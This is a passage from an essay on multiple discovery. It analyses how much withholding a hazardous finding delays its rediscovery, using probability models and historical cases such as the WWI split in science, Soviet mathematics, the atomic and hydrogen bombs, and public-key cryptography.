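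The length of the wait can't be the whole explanation, because many of Potter's pairs were close together. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and two groups invented the electron microscope within about a year of each other. Fame probably explains some of the rest, because historians have searched for every forerunner of famous inventions like the light bulb, but nobody has done so for minor ones like an improved hinge. Potter would have liked to check a sample of lesser inventions, but he doubts that enough records exist.

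Clancy and Potter both favour the explanation that important problems attract more people. Everyone could see that steel rusted and that miners' lamps caused explosions, so many inventors worked on both problems with much the same materials. According to Potter, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested this idea directly with the protein archive. They estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone began work on it. To do this, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the structure from facts biologists already knew, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers discussed it. Among the first structures of each protein, the least promising were in races less than 6% of the time, and the most promising more than 10% of the time.

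The teams behaved as if they knew this. They finished the more promising structures more than two months sooner, and the results were less accurate. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein described projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how promising the projects sounded. The researchers expected more competition for the ones that sounded more promising.

Other studies connect importance with duplication, though less directly. Hagstrom found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery by a rival. Cotropia and Schwartz found that patent examiners used valuable patents more often than worthless ones to reject later applications. In both cases, however, the importance may have become clear only afterwards, and a famous patent is also more tempting to copy.

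A rise from 6% to 10% still leaves the rate far below Potter's 38%. Hill and Stein's predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in citations, so they probably put many proteins in the wrong group, which would understate the effect of importance. Potter's inventions are also far more exceptional than the most promising twentieth of proteins. Both points suggest that duplication rises steeply for the most important discoveries. But the protein data do not show such a rise, and it would be a mistake to treat Potter's 38% as the normal rate for any problem considered important.

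### Weapons that states want and findings nobody expected

A new weapon that several governments want is clearly important before anyone invents it. Officials know how they would use it, and they can pay large teams to look for it. If one team refuses, the others have the same reasons to continue. Potter's sample is therefore a better guide to such a weapon than the average patent is, and a scientist who expects somebody else to build it may well be right.

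Two things could make duplication less likely than Potter's figures suggest. First, most of his inventors could work with a small workshop or laboratory, whereas only a few governments could build a weapon that needs a huge factory. Second, demand does not guarantee success. Everyone could see the demand for artificial ammonia, and several groups tried similar methods, but only Haber and Bosch made the process work. A government that refused to build a weapon might therefore remove one of only two or three serious attempts.

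A hazardous finding that nobody expected is probably less likely to be duplicated. For example, a laboratory trying to make a vaccine might alter an animal virus and find that it kills vaccinated animals. Nobody would have been looking for this result, and perhaps nobody else would have planned the same experiment. The rates for ordinary papers are a better starting point here, and they suggest a chance of duplication of a few per cent over the life of a project. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile when it depends on ideas whose importance is clear only in retrospect, because few people are working on them. Having so few people at work on such ideas also makes them easier to hold back.

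Potter is less sure that these ideas are rare finds. His list includes some inventions and discoveries whose importance people recognised only later, such as electrical induction, which Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry discovered separately at about the same time. The overall rate of duplication was still high, but Potter calls this weak evidence because he did not separate the discoveries people had foreseen from those they had not. If the foreseen ones made up most of his list, they could explain the high rate almost by themselves.

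When many people use the same equipment, they can also duplicate an unexpected finding without looking for it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 with a kind of tube that many physics laboratories owned. Five years earlier, Arthur Goodspeed in Philadelphia had accidentally made an X-ray photograph, but he realised what it was only after Röntgen's announcement. The chance that somebody else would have identified X-rays within a few years was surely much higher than 3%. For the vaccine laboratory, then, it matters how many other groups are altering the same virus in similar ways, even if none of them is interested in weapons.

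The low rate of duplication for unexpected findings also depends on their staying unexpected. Once the laboratory announces that such a virus is possible, other people know there is something to find and can see its importance beforehand, even if the paper leaves out the method. The researchers who made the finding are also badly placed to judge how likely a duplicate was before the announcement, because the danger seems obvious to them now. They would do better to recall what they expected before the experiment and find out who else was planning to do it.

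## Probability models of rediscovery and delay

Probability models can estimate how many possible discoveries nobody made, and how much later a discovery would have been made if its first discoverer had held back. Counts of duplicates alone do not provide either figure, and the estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, offered one of the simplest models in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). A thousand blindfolded men stand around a tree with a thousand apples, and each man grabs one at random. The apples are possible discoveries and the men are scientists. An apple grabbed by only one man is a singleton, and an apple grabbed by two or more is a multiple.

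If a thousand men each reach for one of a thousand apples at random, each man has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing any particular apple. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. On average, 368 apples are left on the tree, 368 are reached for by one man, and 264 by two or more. Merton's collection also contained 264 multiples, which makes it easy to compare with the model.

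| Number of discoverers | Price's apples | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | Fewer than 1 | 11 |

The model fails for the largest groups but fits the rest surprisingly well. It assumes that the men have no talent and that all the apples are equally ripe, yet it predicts about as many pairs and triplets as Merton found in the history of science.

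### How many discoveries nobody makes

Price's figures follow the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many independent chances to happen. The model needs only one number, m, the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. The average includes the possible discoveries that nobody makes. If e is the constant 2.718, then:

- the chance that nobody makes a given discovery is e^−m
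- the chance that exactly one person makes it is m·e^−m
- the share of multiples among the discoveries that people do make is 1 − m·e^−m/(1 − e^−m)

The last formula divides the number of singletons by the number of discoveries made and subtracts the result from one. Price's tree has as many men as apples, so m is 1. In that case, 37% of the possible discoveries go unmade, and 42% of those made are multiples.

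The formula also works in reverse: given the share of multiples, it gives the share of discoveries that everyone missed. The figures below illustrate the formula and are not measurements.

| m | Multiples among discoveries made | Possible discoveries that nobody makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3% | 94% |
| 0.89 | 38% | 41% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |
| 4.6 | 95% | 1% |

The 38% is the share of famous inventions with at least two successes or near-successes in Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, and 3% is typical of the counts for ordinary papers. If the model is right, about two in five possible inventions would go unmade even at Potter's rate, so multiples can be common even when many discoveries are missed. If scientists missed only one possible discovery in a hundred, about 95% of the discoveries they made would be multiples. Merton, who thought most duplicates are never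 recorded, might have accepted a figure that high, but no systematic count comes close.

*Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's summaries of his own publications, describes his 1978 test of the model. He found that it predicted almost all the variation in how many multiples had two, three or more discoverers, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that discoveries are not probable enough "to avoid a large proportion of total failures", and that scientific progress is largely indeterminate. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations of multiples: chance, genius and the spirit of the times. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times.

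Kevin Kelly draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Simonton's work in *What Technology Wants*, the book that contains his chapter *Convergence*. He argues that if discoveries are inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable, and that the Poisson pattern suggests that who found what was essentially random. Kelly has a point about the people, because in Price's model it makes no difference which man picks which apple, and if one man goes home, another may well take his apple. But 368 apples stay on the tree even when the men are interchangeable, so the Poisson curve can't be evidence that every discovery was inevitable.

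### Whether the missed discoveries are real

Nobody has a list of the discoveries that people could have made but didn't, so Simonton estimated their number by fitting a Poisson distribution to the multiples and extending it to where there were no data. The multiples alone are enough to estimate the distribution's mean, m, because the ratio of triplets to pairs is m/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets is m/4, and so on. If the model were exactly right, every such ratio would give the same m. Merton's collection gives about 0.85 from the triplets and pairs, 1.3 from the quadruplets and triplets, and 1.8 from the quintuplets and quadruplets. These values are not wildly different, but they rise each time, and the estimate of missed discoveries assumes that m is constant.

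In 1986, Simonton ran six computer simulations of discovery, adding complications such as scientists hearing about each other's successes and failures. He reported that the simulations all produced the same pattern of discoveries made by two, three or more scientists, but differed in how many discoveries nobody made. The historical lists of multiple discoveries therefore can't establish that number, however well a model fits them.

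If Price's men took turns and could see which apples were gone, each would take a different one, and they would pick all thousand without producing a single multiple. The 3% share for ordinary papers might therefore mean that scientists miss most of what they could discover, or that they are good at avoiding duplicating each other's work.

"Never made" is also too strong a description of the discoveries represented by apples left on the tree. Each man in Price's model picks only once, but scientists can try again later. Suppose m is 0.89 for each decade of research. Then 41% of the possible discoveries will remain unmade after ten years, 17% after twenty, and 7% after thirty. Simonton's result is evidence against the claim that every discovery comes soon after its preconditions, but it is much weaker evidence that some discoveries would never come at all.

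### How publication hides rediscovery

Because publication usually stops other people from looking, the historical record includes repeat discoveries made before the news spread, but few of those that would have come later. This makes multiples look more simultaneous than they otherwise would. If a discovery would have had a second discoverer after one year and a third after thirty, the record usually shows only the second. Kelly reports that in Simonton's cases, the gap between the first and last discoverers of a multiple has shrunk over the centuries. That could mean discoveries now come more readily, but faster news would shrink the gap anyway by stopping the latecomers.

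In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued that the historical lists fit a distribution in which each discovery makes a further one less likely, because scientists communicate. Simonton replied that this effect was too small to matter, and that their model also implied that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. His own estimates of the effect from three collections were slightly positive, as if one discovery made another more likely. A simpler explanation is that some discoveries are easier than others. If a discovery already has three discoverers, it was probably easy, so a fourth is less surprising.

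Simonton's reply doesn't remove the problem for anyone estimating a rediscovery rate. Suppose 3% of discoveries in some field are duplicated before news of them spreads. If the news takes six months to spread, the rediscovery rate is about 6% a year, but if it takes three years, the rate is about 1% a year. Someone who withholds a discovery prolongs the time during which others don't know about it, so they need to know the yearly rate, not just the share of duplicates.

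### Easy discoveries and obscure ones

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found stronger evidence that discoveries differ in how many people reach them. They looked for highly cited papers that had displaced an older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new one without the old. If several papers displaced the same predecessor, Li and colleagues counted them as a multiple. For example, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of mathematical proof.

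Among 12,564 such papers, there were more very large groups than the Poisson model predicts. Displacing the same paper is a loose test of multiple discovery, since two authors can improve on a predecessor in different ways. But Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's collection, in a larger collection of Simonton's, and in the Protein Data Bank. These results only partly contradict Simonton. The Poisson model predicts most of Merton's multiples because most are pairs and triplets, but it fails badly for the eleven with six or more discoverers.

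Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their data don't show this, because all four collections contain only discoveries that somebody made. They also say that funding and infrastructure affect how and when breakthroughs happen, which means restraint could delay them.

The number of missed discoveries can be much larger if some discoveries are more obvious than others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible discoveries are obvious, with an average of two discoverers each, and the other 900 are obscure, with an average of 0.1. People will make about 86 of the obvious ones and 86 of the obscure ones. About 37% of the discoveries made will be multiples, close to Potter's share for inventions. But people will miss 828 of the 1,000, almost twice as many as in the simple model with the same share of multiples.

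Even so, people miss only about 14 of the obvious hundred. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one discovery. Kelly asked two people who run companies that produce patentable ideas how often others had the same ideas. Nathan Myhrvold of Intellectual Ventures said about 20%, as far as the company knew. Jay Walker of Walker Digital said the rate depended on the area and was probably 100% for tools in a crowded one like e-commerce.

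### How long the wait is

Price's model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate a delay. Suppose instead that n groups are looking for the same discovery, and each would make it independently at a constant rate of h per year. The rates add, so the expected wait until the first group succeeds is 1/(nh) years. If k of the groups abstain, the expected wait becomes 1/((n − k)h) years.

*Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) contains a similar theorem about a search with several branches. Each branch in effect has an independent chance of success in every round, and the search ends at the first success. If these chances are small and similar across branches, running K branches cuts the expected time to roughly 1/K of what a single branch would need.

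If five groups each have a 10% chance per year, the expected wait is 1/(5 × 0.1), or two years. The table shows how the wait changes as groups drop out, and how it changes if h is ten times higher.

| Groups that abstain | Expected wait if h = 0.1 | Added by the latest group to abstain | Expected wait if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | | 2.4 months |
| One | 2.5 years | 6 months | 3 months |
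| Two | 3.3 years | 10 months | 4 months |
| Three | 5 years | 20 months | 6 months |
| Four | 10 years | 5 years | 12 months |

h is a rate, so a value of 1 means one success per year on average, and a lone group would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing in its first year. The expected waits are also averages. With all five groups searching at the lower rate, half of all such discoveries would come within about 17 months, but one in ten would take longer than four and a half years.

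One group that abstains alone delays the discovery by only six months. This is roughly the situation Hinton described, and his excuse has some force here, since four other groups are still looking. But the fourth group to abstain adds five years, even though it is no better at research than the first, because its departure removes half of the remaining effort rather than a fifth. If the last group also stops, the discovery won't be made until somebody new starts looking.

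The early abstainers also contribute to the delay, because the fourth group adds five years only if three others have already stopped. Together, the four groups delay the discovery by eight years, an average of two years per group, which is four times what any of them could have achieved alone. A group that considers only its own abstention, assuming everyone else carries on, will therefore underestimate what an agreement could do. But a single group outside the agreement limits the expected wait to ten years, and ignoring this would lead to an overestimate.

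AI systems that do research might raise h tenfold, which would divide every wait and every delay by ten. If four of five groups abstained, the wait would still be five times as long, but the added delay would be less than ten months instead of eight years. To restore the ten-year wait, the one remaining group would have to cut its effort by nine-tenths.

In the model, a group that has made a hazardous discovery can also gain more time by keeping it secret than it could have expected to gain by never searching. If one of the five groups makes the discovery and tells nobody, the other four need another 2.5 years on average. If that group had never searched, the average delay would have been six months, because it had a one in five chance of being first. The 2.5-year figure assumes that the secret doesn't leak.

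Groups are rarely equal, and the delay depends on which one stops. Suppose one group has a rate of 0.3 per year and the other four have 0.05 each. The expected wait is still two years with all five searching. If one of the weaker groups abstains, the wait rises by less than three months, but if the strongest abstains, it rises to five years. Merton's view that it would take a considerable number of ordinary scientists to replace a great one has the same implication.

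### Twenty years without a repeat

Clancy used the observed rates of duplication to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if the person working on it drops it. He supposed that a project takes a year from conception to publication and that a rival has a 2% or 3% chance of publishing first during that year. If the rival's chance stays the same after the person gives up, there is a 97% or 98% chance each year that nobody publishes the idea. Over twenty years, this compounds to a 54% to 67% chance that nobody publishes it.

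If the project takes two years, the same 2% or 3% implies a yearly rate about half as high, and the chance that nobody repeats the discovery in twenty years rises to between 74% and 82%. Clancy also considered an important idea, for which the yearly chance might be 10%. The chance that nobody repeats it in twenty years is then only 12%.

| Chance per year that somebody else makes it | Nobody has after 5 years | Nobody has after 20 years | Average wait |
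|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 10 years |

The five-year figures and average waits are illustrations that extend Clancy's calculation. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, someone else will very likely make the discovery within a generation, but withholding it still has a better than even chance of delaying it by at least five years.

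Clancy gives two reasons for caution. His calculation treats all ideas alike, and it assumes that the chance of rediscovery never changes.

Assuming that all ideas are equally likely to be rediscovered can mislead even someone with only one secret to keep, because they don't know how likely theirs is. Suppose they think the annual rate of rediscovery is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The chance that nobody repeats the discovery in twenty years is then about 39%, the average of 67% and 12%. Using the average rate of 6% instead would give only 29%. If twenty years pass without a repeat, they should raise their probability that the rate is 2% from 50% to about 85%.

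### When the chance changes

Merton thought the chance of discovery changes over time. Simonton, in *Creativity in Science*, quotes him as saying that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" as the necessary knowledge accumulates and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. In the waiting-time model, more knowledge raises h and more attention raises n. Restraint lowers n, but it has little effect on knowledge that accumulates for other reasons, such as better microscopes or cheaper computers.

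If h rises over time, restraint delays discovery less. Suppose each group's rate starts at zero and climbs by 0.02 a year, reaching 0.1 after five years. Five groups then take about four years on average, and one group takes about nine. If four of the five groups abstain, the wait is a little more than twice as long, compared with five times as long under a constant rate. The difference arises because the remaining group's rate keeps rising while it works.

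Faster growth further shortens the delay that restraint can cause. If h doubles every year, it becomes five times as high in about 2.3 years, so one group is then as likely to succeed as five groups were at the start. If four of five groups abstain, the expected wait therefore grows by at most about 2.3 years, however low the initial rate. When a discovery's preconditions improve this quickly, the speed of improvement matters more than the number of groups.

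A new idea about where to look can raise h as much as a new instrument can. Simonton recounts an informal experiment in which the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon asked eight colleagues skilled in applied mathematics for a smooth function to fit data that followed one kind of curve for large values and a straight line for small ones. Within minutes, five of them found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies, which had earned Planck a Nobel Prize.

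Some of the colleagues may have half-remembered the formula from their training. They also started from a clear statement of the problem, which Planck had to work out for himself. But if stating the problem was most of the difficulty, withholding the formula while publishing the problem would have delayed the discovery very little. To delay a discovery, scientists need to withhold the clues that make it easy as well as the discovery itself.

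The chance of rediscovery can also fall over time. Clancy suggests this may happen as researchers turn to other questions. If five groups each start with a discovery rate of 0.1 per year and their rates halve every year, there is about a 49% chance that none of them ever makes the discovery. If four abstain at the start, the chance rises to 87%. In a field that people are leaving, restraint might therefore prevent a discovery rather than only delay it, since interest may run out before anyone succeeds.

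### When groups succeed or fail together

The waiting-time model assumes that each group's chance of making the discovery is independent of the others'. This is often untrue of groups that read the same papers and use the same equipment, because they may all follow the same promising approach or overlook the same possibility.

Suppose there is an even chance that the approach the five groups share is a good one. If it is, each group has a discovery rate of 0.19 a year, and if it isn't, each has a rate of only 0.01. The average is still 0.1. If the groups were independent, the chance that all five would fail to make the discovery within ten years would be less than 1%. With the shared approach, it is 30%. The discovery is less certain than the number of groups suggests, because adding more groups doesn't help much if they are all making the same mistake.

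Restraint also has less effect when the groups share an approach. Four abstentions then raise the chance that nobody makes the discovery within ten years from 30% to 53%, compared with a rise from under 1% to 37% when the groups are independent. Much of the uncertainty with a shared approach is about whether it works at all, which a group can't change by staying out.

In the most extreme case, all five groups are waiting for the same event, such as the sale of a new instrument, and will make the discovery as soon as it happens. Up to four groups can then abstain without causing any delay. If none abstains, the discovery will appear in a list like Ogburn and Thomas's with five names and a single date, even if the groups waited thirty years for the instrument. Close dates can therefore be good evidence that one scientist's restraint would have achieved little, but they are not evidence that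 the discovery was easy or that it had to come when it did.

Groups also respond to each other's decisions. If one leaves a promising field, its funders may pay a newcomer to take its place, returning n to five before there is much delay. But if the groups were racing, those that remain may slow down when a rival drops out, making the delay longer than the formula predicts. Whether these responses shorten or lengthen the delay probably depends on why the group left and whether the others know. A public warning that a discovery is dangerous could persuade other groups to stop or attract new ones.

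## Secret and isolated research that others repeated

When a group keeps a discovery secret, or a war keeps the news from crossing a border, others may keep looking for it because they haven't seen it published. The time until one of them succeeds directly measures the wait for a rediscovery, which probability models can only estimate.

These natural tests are imperfect. Isolation cuts people off from many useful results at once, which slows them down more than one withheld discovery would. Historians also learn of a secret discovery only after somebody reveals it, and governments have less reason to keep a discovery secret once others have made it. Discoveries that nobody has repeated are therefore more likely to still be secret, so the gaps historians can measure between a secret discovery and its repetition are probably shorter than usual.

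### Science divided by the First World War

In 1914 scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with most of their colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals from the other side arrived more than a year late, according to Clancy, and international conferences largely ceased. After the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the split using papers from 160 leading journals. The share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%. Most scientists apparently didn't know what the other side had found, since citations to the enemy's prewar work did not fall as sharply. They should have if scientists were reading enemy papers and refusing to cite them out of patriotism.

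The two camps also drifted apart in what they studied. Iaria and colleagues compared the wording of paper titles and found that similarity to papers from the other camp fell by half a standard deviation, relative to similarity to papers from home. Clancy points out that this gap grew each year until the war ended, then stopped growing but did not close. If the state of knowledge in 1914 had determined what scientists would study next, the two sides' research should have stayed more similar. But titles are only a rough guide, and two camps can study mostly different things and still both make the few discoveries that matter most.

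Isolation also made scientists less productive. American biochemists had relied heavily on research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on work done at home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work introduced fewer new technical terms and did less research that earned Nobel nominations. An Allied chemist who failed to repeat a German discovery had also lost access to hundreds of other German results that might have helped. If a group withholds one finding while the rest of science stays open, somebody will probably repeat that finding sooner than the wartime figures suggest.

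### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet mathematicians were isolated for much longer. The authorities opened their foreign mail and required special permission to publish abroad. In 1936 a political campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, a prominent Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Russian.

Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* shows that American and Soviet mathematicians had come to focus on different fields by the late 1980s. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 on statistics.

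Borjas and Doran attribute much of this to which mathematicians happened to found schools in each country. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold drew young Russians into dynamical systems, and the United States had nobody quite like them. They also write that American work on the topology of manifolds "was never replicated in the Soviet Union". This seems too strong, since Sergei Novikov of Moscow won the Fields Medal in 1970 largely for his work on manifolds. Politics and money also had an effect. Statistics was risky in a country where the figures were sensitive, and fields that needed equipment got little Soviet funding.

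The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years, although he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, then introduced him to a large body of Soviet work on such problems. No American had developed the methods in those two decades, even though many capable people had wanted the answer.

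After 1990 the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose to 40% above their previous trend, so Americans had evidently been missing useful results. But many of those papers had long been available in translation, so Americans may have missed them through inattention as well as isolation. Borjas and Doran mention a radiation belt around the Earth that Soviet rockets detected in 1959. Reports of it appeared in English translation in 1960 and 1961. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites, launched the previous August, had discovered the same belt.

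Some important ideas appeared on both sides of the Iron Curtain within a few years of each other. In 1971, Stephen Cook in Toronto published the central theorem on NP-completeness, which identifies a class of problems that are all equally hard for computers. Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in Moscow in 1973.

Clancy notes that if Soviet discoveries were duplicated at the same rates as ordinary papers, most should have been unknown to Americans in 1990, yet their arrival did not obviously transform mathematics. The most important ideas may have already got through the Iron Curtain, or both sides may have found them. Clancy suggests looking for American equivalents of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West, but nobody seems to have done this.

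### Nuclear physics in wartime

All five major powers in the Second World War had atomic bomb programmes. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) treats these programmes as something of a natural experiment, because they worked on the same problem largely in secret from one another.

The idea of a nuclear chain reaction shows how suddenly a rediscovery rate can change. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in Britain, thought of it in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. Lev Landau had the same idea in the Soviet Union in 1934 but did little with it. As far as Ord reports, nobody else thought of it for more than four years. In January 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, and Szilard tried to keep them quiet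 too late to contain the news.

Other steps were harder than they look in hindsight. British and Soviet scientists each worked out an idea essential to a uranium bomb. The American programme missed it for two years, until the British explained it, and the German programme apparently never considered it. American, British and Soviet teams all tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and gave up. Small teams succeeded after the war, using engineering techniques that already existed during it. Ord thinks the wartime teams could have succeeded too, but committed to a basic design too early.

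The historian Spencer Weart traced one piece of this physics, the *four-factor formula*, in *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977). The formula multiplies four quantities to predict whether a chain reaction in a reactor will sustain itself. Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered it independently at least six times. This is one of the strongest known cases of multiple discovery, because secrecy separated the groups and they all reached the same formula.

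Most of the six groups then ignored the formula. Only the French team and Fermi's team in Chicago combined it with experiments, and they did so in entirely different ways. Weart concludes that simultaneous discovery does not mean that physics had to develop in one inevitable pattern. If one physicist had withheld the formula, the others would hardly have noticed. Stopping the work of Fermi's team would have mattered much more, because only the French team had also been using the formula to guide experiments, and the German invasion had broken that team up in 1940.

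### Nine physicists in Philadelphia

After the war, many scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They said Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would slow them only slightly. William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania decided to demonstrate this. They had spent the war working on radar, had no access to bomb research and were free to say what they liked.

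Wellerstein (2012) tells the story from government files in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. In the autumn of 1945 the nine gave a series of seminars on nuclear physics, each on a topic outside the speaker's expertise. They used published prewar research and the Smyth report, an official history that the government had released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. By early 1946 they had written a book. One chapter described, in simplified form, a bomb design that the government kept secret until 1951.

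Officials suspected a leak. When one of them asked how the group knew the rate at which American reactors made plutonium, Stephens answered that the physicist Niels Bohr had given it to the New York Times. William Parsons, who had helped develop the bomb, thought the group could have tried out guesses on friends who had worked at Los Alamos and watched how they reacted, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein gives no evidence that they did this, but it would be difficult to rule out.

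The censors could not easily ask the authors to remove the sensitive passage without confirming that it was correct. The authors eventually agreed to cut it, and the book came out in 1948 to almost no notice. By then 30 or 40 copies of the original manuscript and notes had gone out, and the publisher had lost the list of who had them.

The Philadelphia group showed that capable physicists could work out the outline of a secret design within months. But they had two large advantages over anyone working before August 1945. They knew that a bomb worked, and they could read the government's published history of how it was made. Their book also fell far short of a weapon, which would have required factories that no university could build. Their work shows how long a secret lasts after its owner has demonstrated the result and explained much of the background. If the Manhattan Project had stopped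 in 1944 and its work had stayed secret, outsiders could have taken much longer to work out the design.

### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of the American one, so we can't use it to estimate how long independent discovery would have taken. The hydrogen bomb is a more useful case, though a disputed one. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key idea in the United States in 1951, and Soviet physicists found an equivalent in the spring of 1954.

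The physicist Hans Bethe called the American idea a stroke of genius that "does not occur in the normal development of ideas". Teller disagreed, though it meant claiming less credit for himself. He called the idea a fairly small modification of what people already knew in 1946, and said that Bethe or Fermi could have found it if they had applied themselves to it. If the Soviet result was independent, it seems to support Teller.

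In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik compares three explanations of how the Soviets got the idea. German Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet programme, thought that somebody in 1954 saw the importance of a clue in a report the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied in 1948. Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, suspected a new act of espionage in 1954. Gorelik believes that Andrei Sakharov, one of the two leading Soviet theorists, had the idea on his own. None of them has a document that settles the matter. Lev Feoktistov, a Soviet participant, thought the idea had appeared too suddenly to be entirely home-grown, and that a hint of a few words would have been enough for people as experienced as Sakharov.

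Goncharov's evidence has not always supported the espionage explanation. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, wrote that spying had helped early Soviet work but that many important ideas were independent. Physics Today (1996) took his analysis to show that Fuchs's information was not the basis of the Soviet design.

A test can also reveal information without the help of a spy. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in 1990 (republished in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) that fallout from the first American test, in November 1952, may have given Soviet scientists the essential secret. But a Soviet document suggests that Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich were only returning to the relevant line of thought in January 1954. If the fallout did contain the secret, they took more than a year to work it out.

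Three other countries later developed hydrogen bombs. The table shows how long each took from its own first atomic test, because none could have built a hydrogen bomb much before that test.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7.3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6.2 | Disputed |
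| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5.1 | Possible clues from American tests |
| China | 1964 | 1966 | 2.2 | A Soviet design that led nowhere |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8.5 | A tip from abroad |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Time dates the Soviet bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union tested Sakharov's earlier design. American historians usually discount that test because the design could not be scaled up indefinitely, although Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* also finds political reasons for discounting it. Time dates the Chinese bomb to 1967, the year of China's first full-scale test. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* counts only Britain's first successful test, in November 1957.

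China may be the clearest case of a country working alone. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, says that China developed the bomb without foreign help. Its physicists began with an incomplete Soviet design and spent about a year finding that it was a dead end. They then got permission to borrow every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 and read them for clues. They found one sentence that looked useful, a remark that Teller had had a brilliant idea.

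The sentence did not describe the idea. But the Chinese physicists knew there was a working method to find, which American physicists in 1950 did not. This made it reasonable to keep going after two approaches had failed, and to set a target date. Their speed is evidence about what happens when a method is kept secret, but only weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had ever tested a hydrogen bomb.

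France had the same knowledge and took almost four times as long, testing its thermonuclear bomb in August 1968, according to Atomic Archive's *Canopus*. Billaud, who took part in the French programme, writes that the authorities gave thermonuclear research little support until 1966 and that a tip from a foreign source then hastened success. Knowing that something is possible evidently doesn't help much if few people are working on it.

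### Public-key cryptography

The dates are clearer in cryptography, because the secret work stayed hidden while public researchers published theirs. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. *Public-key cryptography* removes this need by using one key to lock a message and another to unlock it, so the owner can make the first key public.

James Ellis, an engineer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle, but for more than three years nobody at GCHQ knew how to build one. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening. A few weeks later Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a different method for agreeing on a key.

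Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in November 1976, together with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had developed a weaker form of the idea in 1974. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced the system now called RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that its researchers had made these discoveries first.

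The secret work preceded the public work by almost seven years for the idea, about three and a half years for Cocks's method and just under three for Williamson's. The two groups found the methods in opposite orders but ended with much the same tools.

GCHQ did little with its discovery, partly because the calculations were too slow for the computers of the time. Academic researchers had a stronger reason to want public-key cryptography because they expected businesses to send large amounts of confidential data between computers. Demand was one of the preconditions for the discovery, and it was growing outside the secret world. Keeping quiet would have failed if GCHQ had hoped to delay the technology for decades, but three to seven years might have been useful if it had wanted only time to prepare.

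### Differential cryptanalysis

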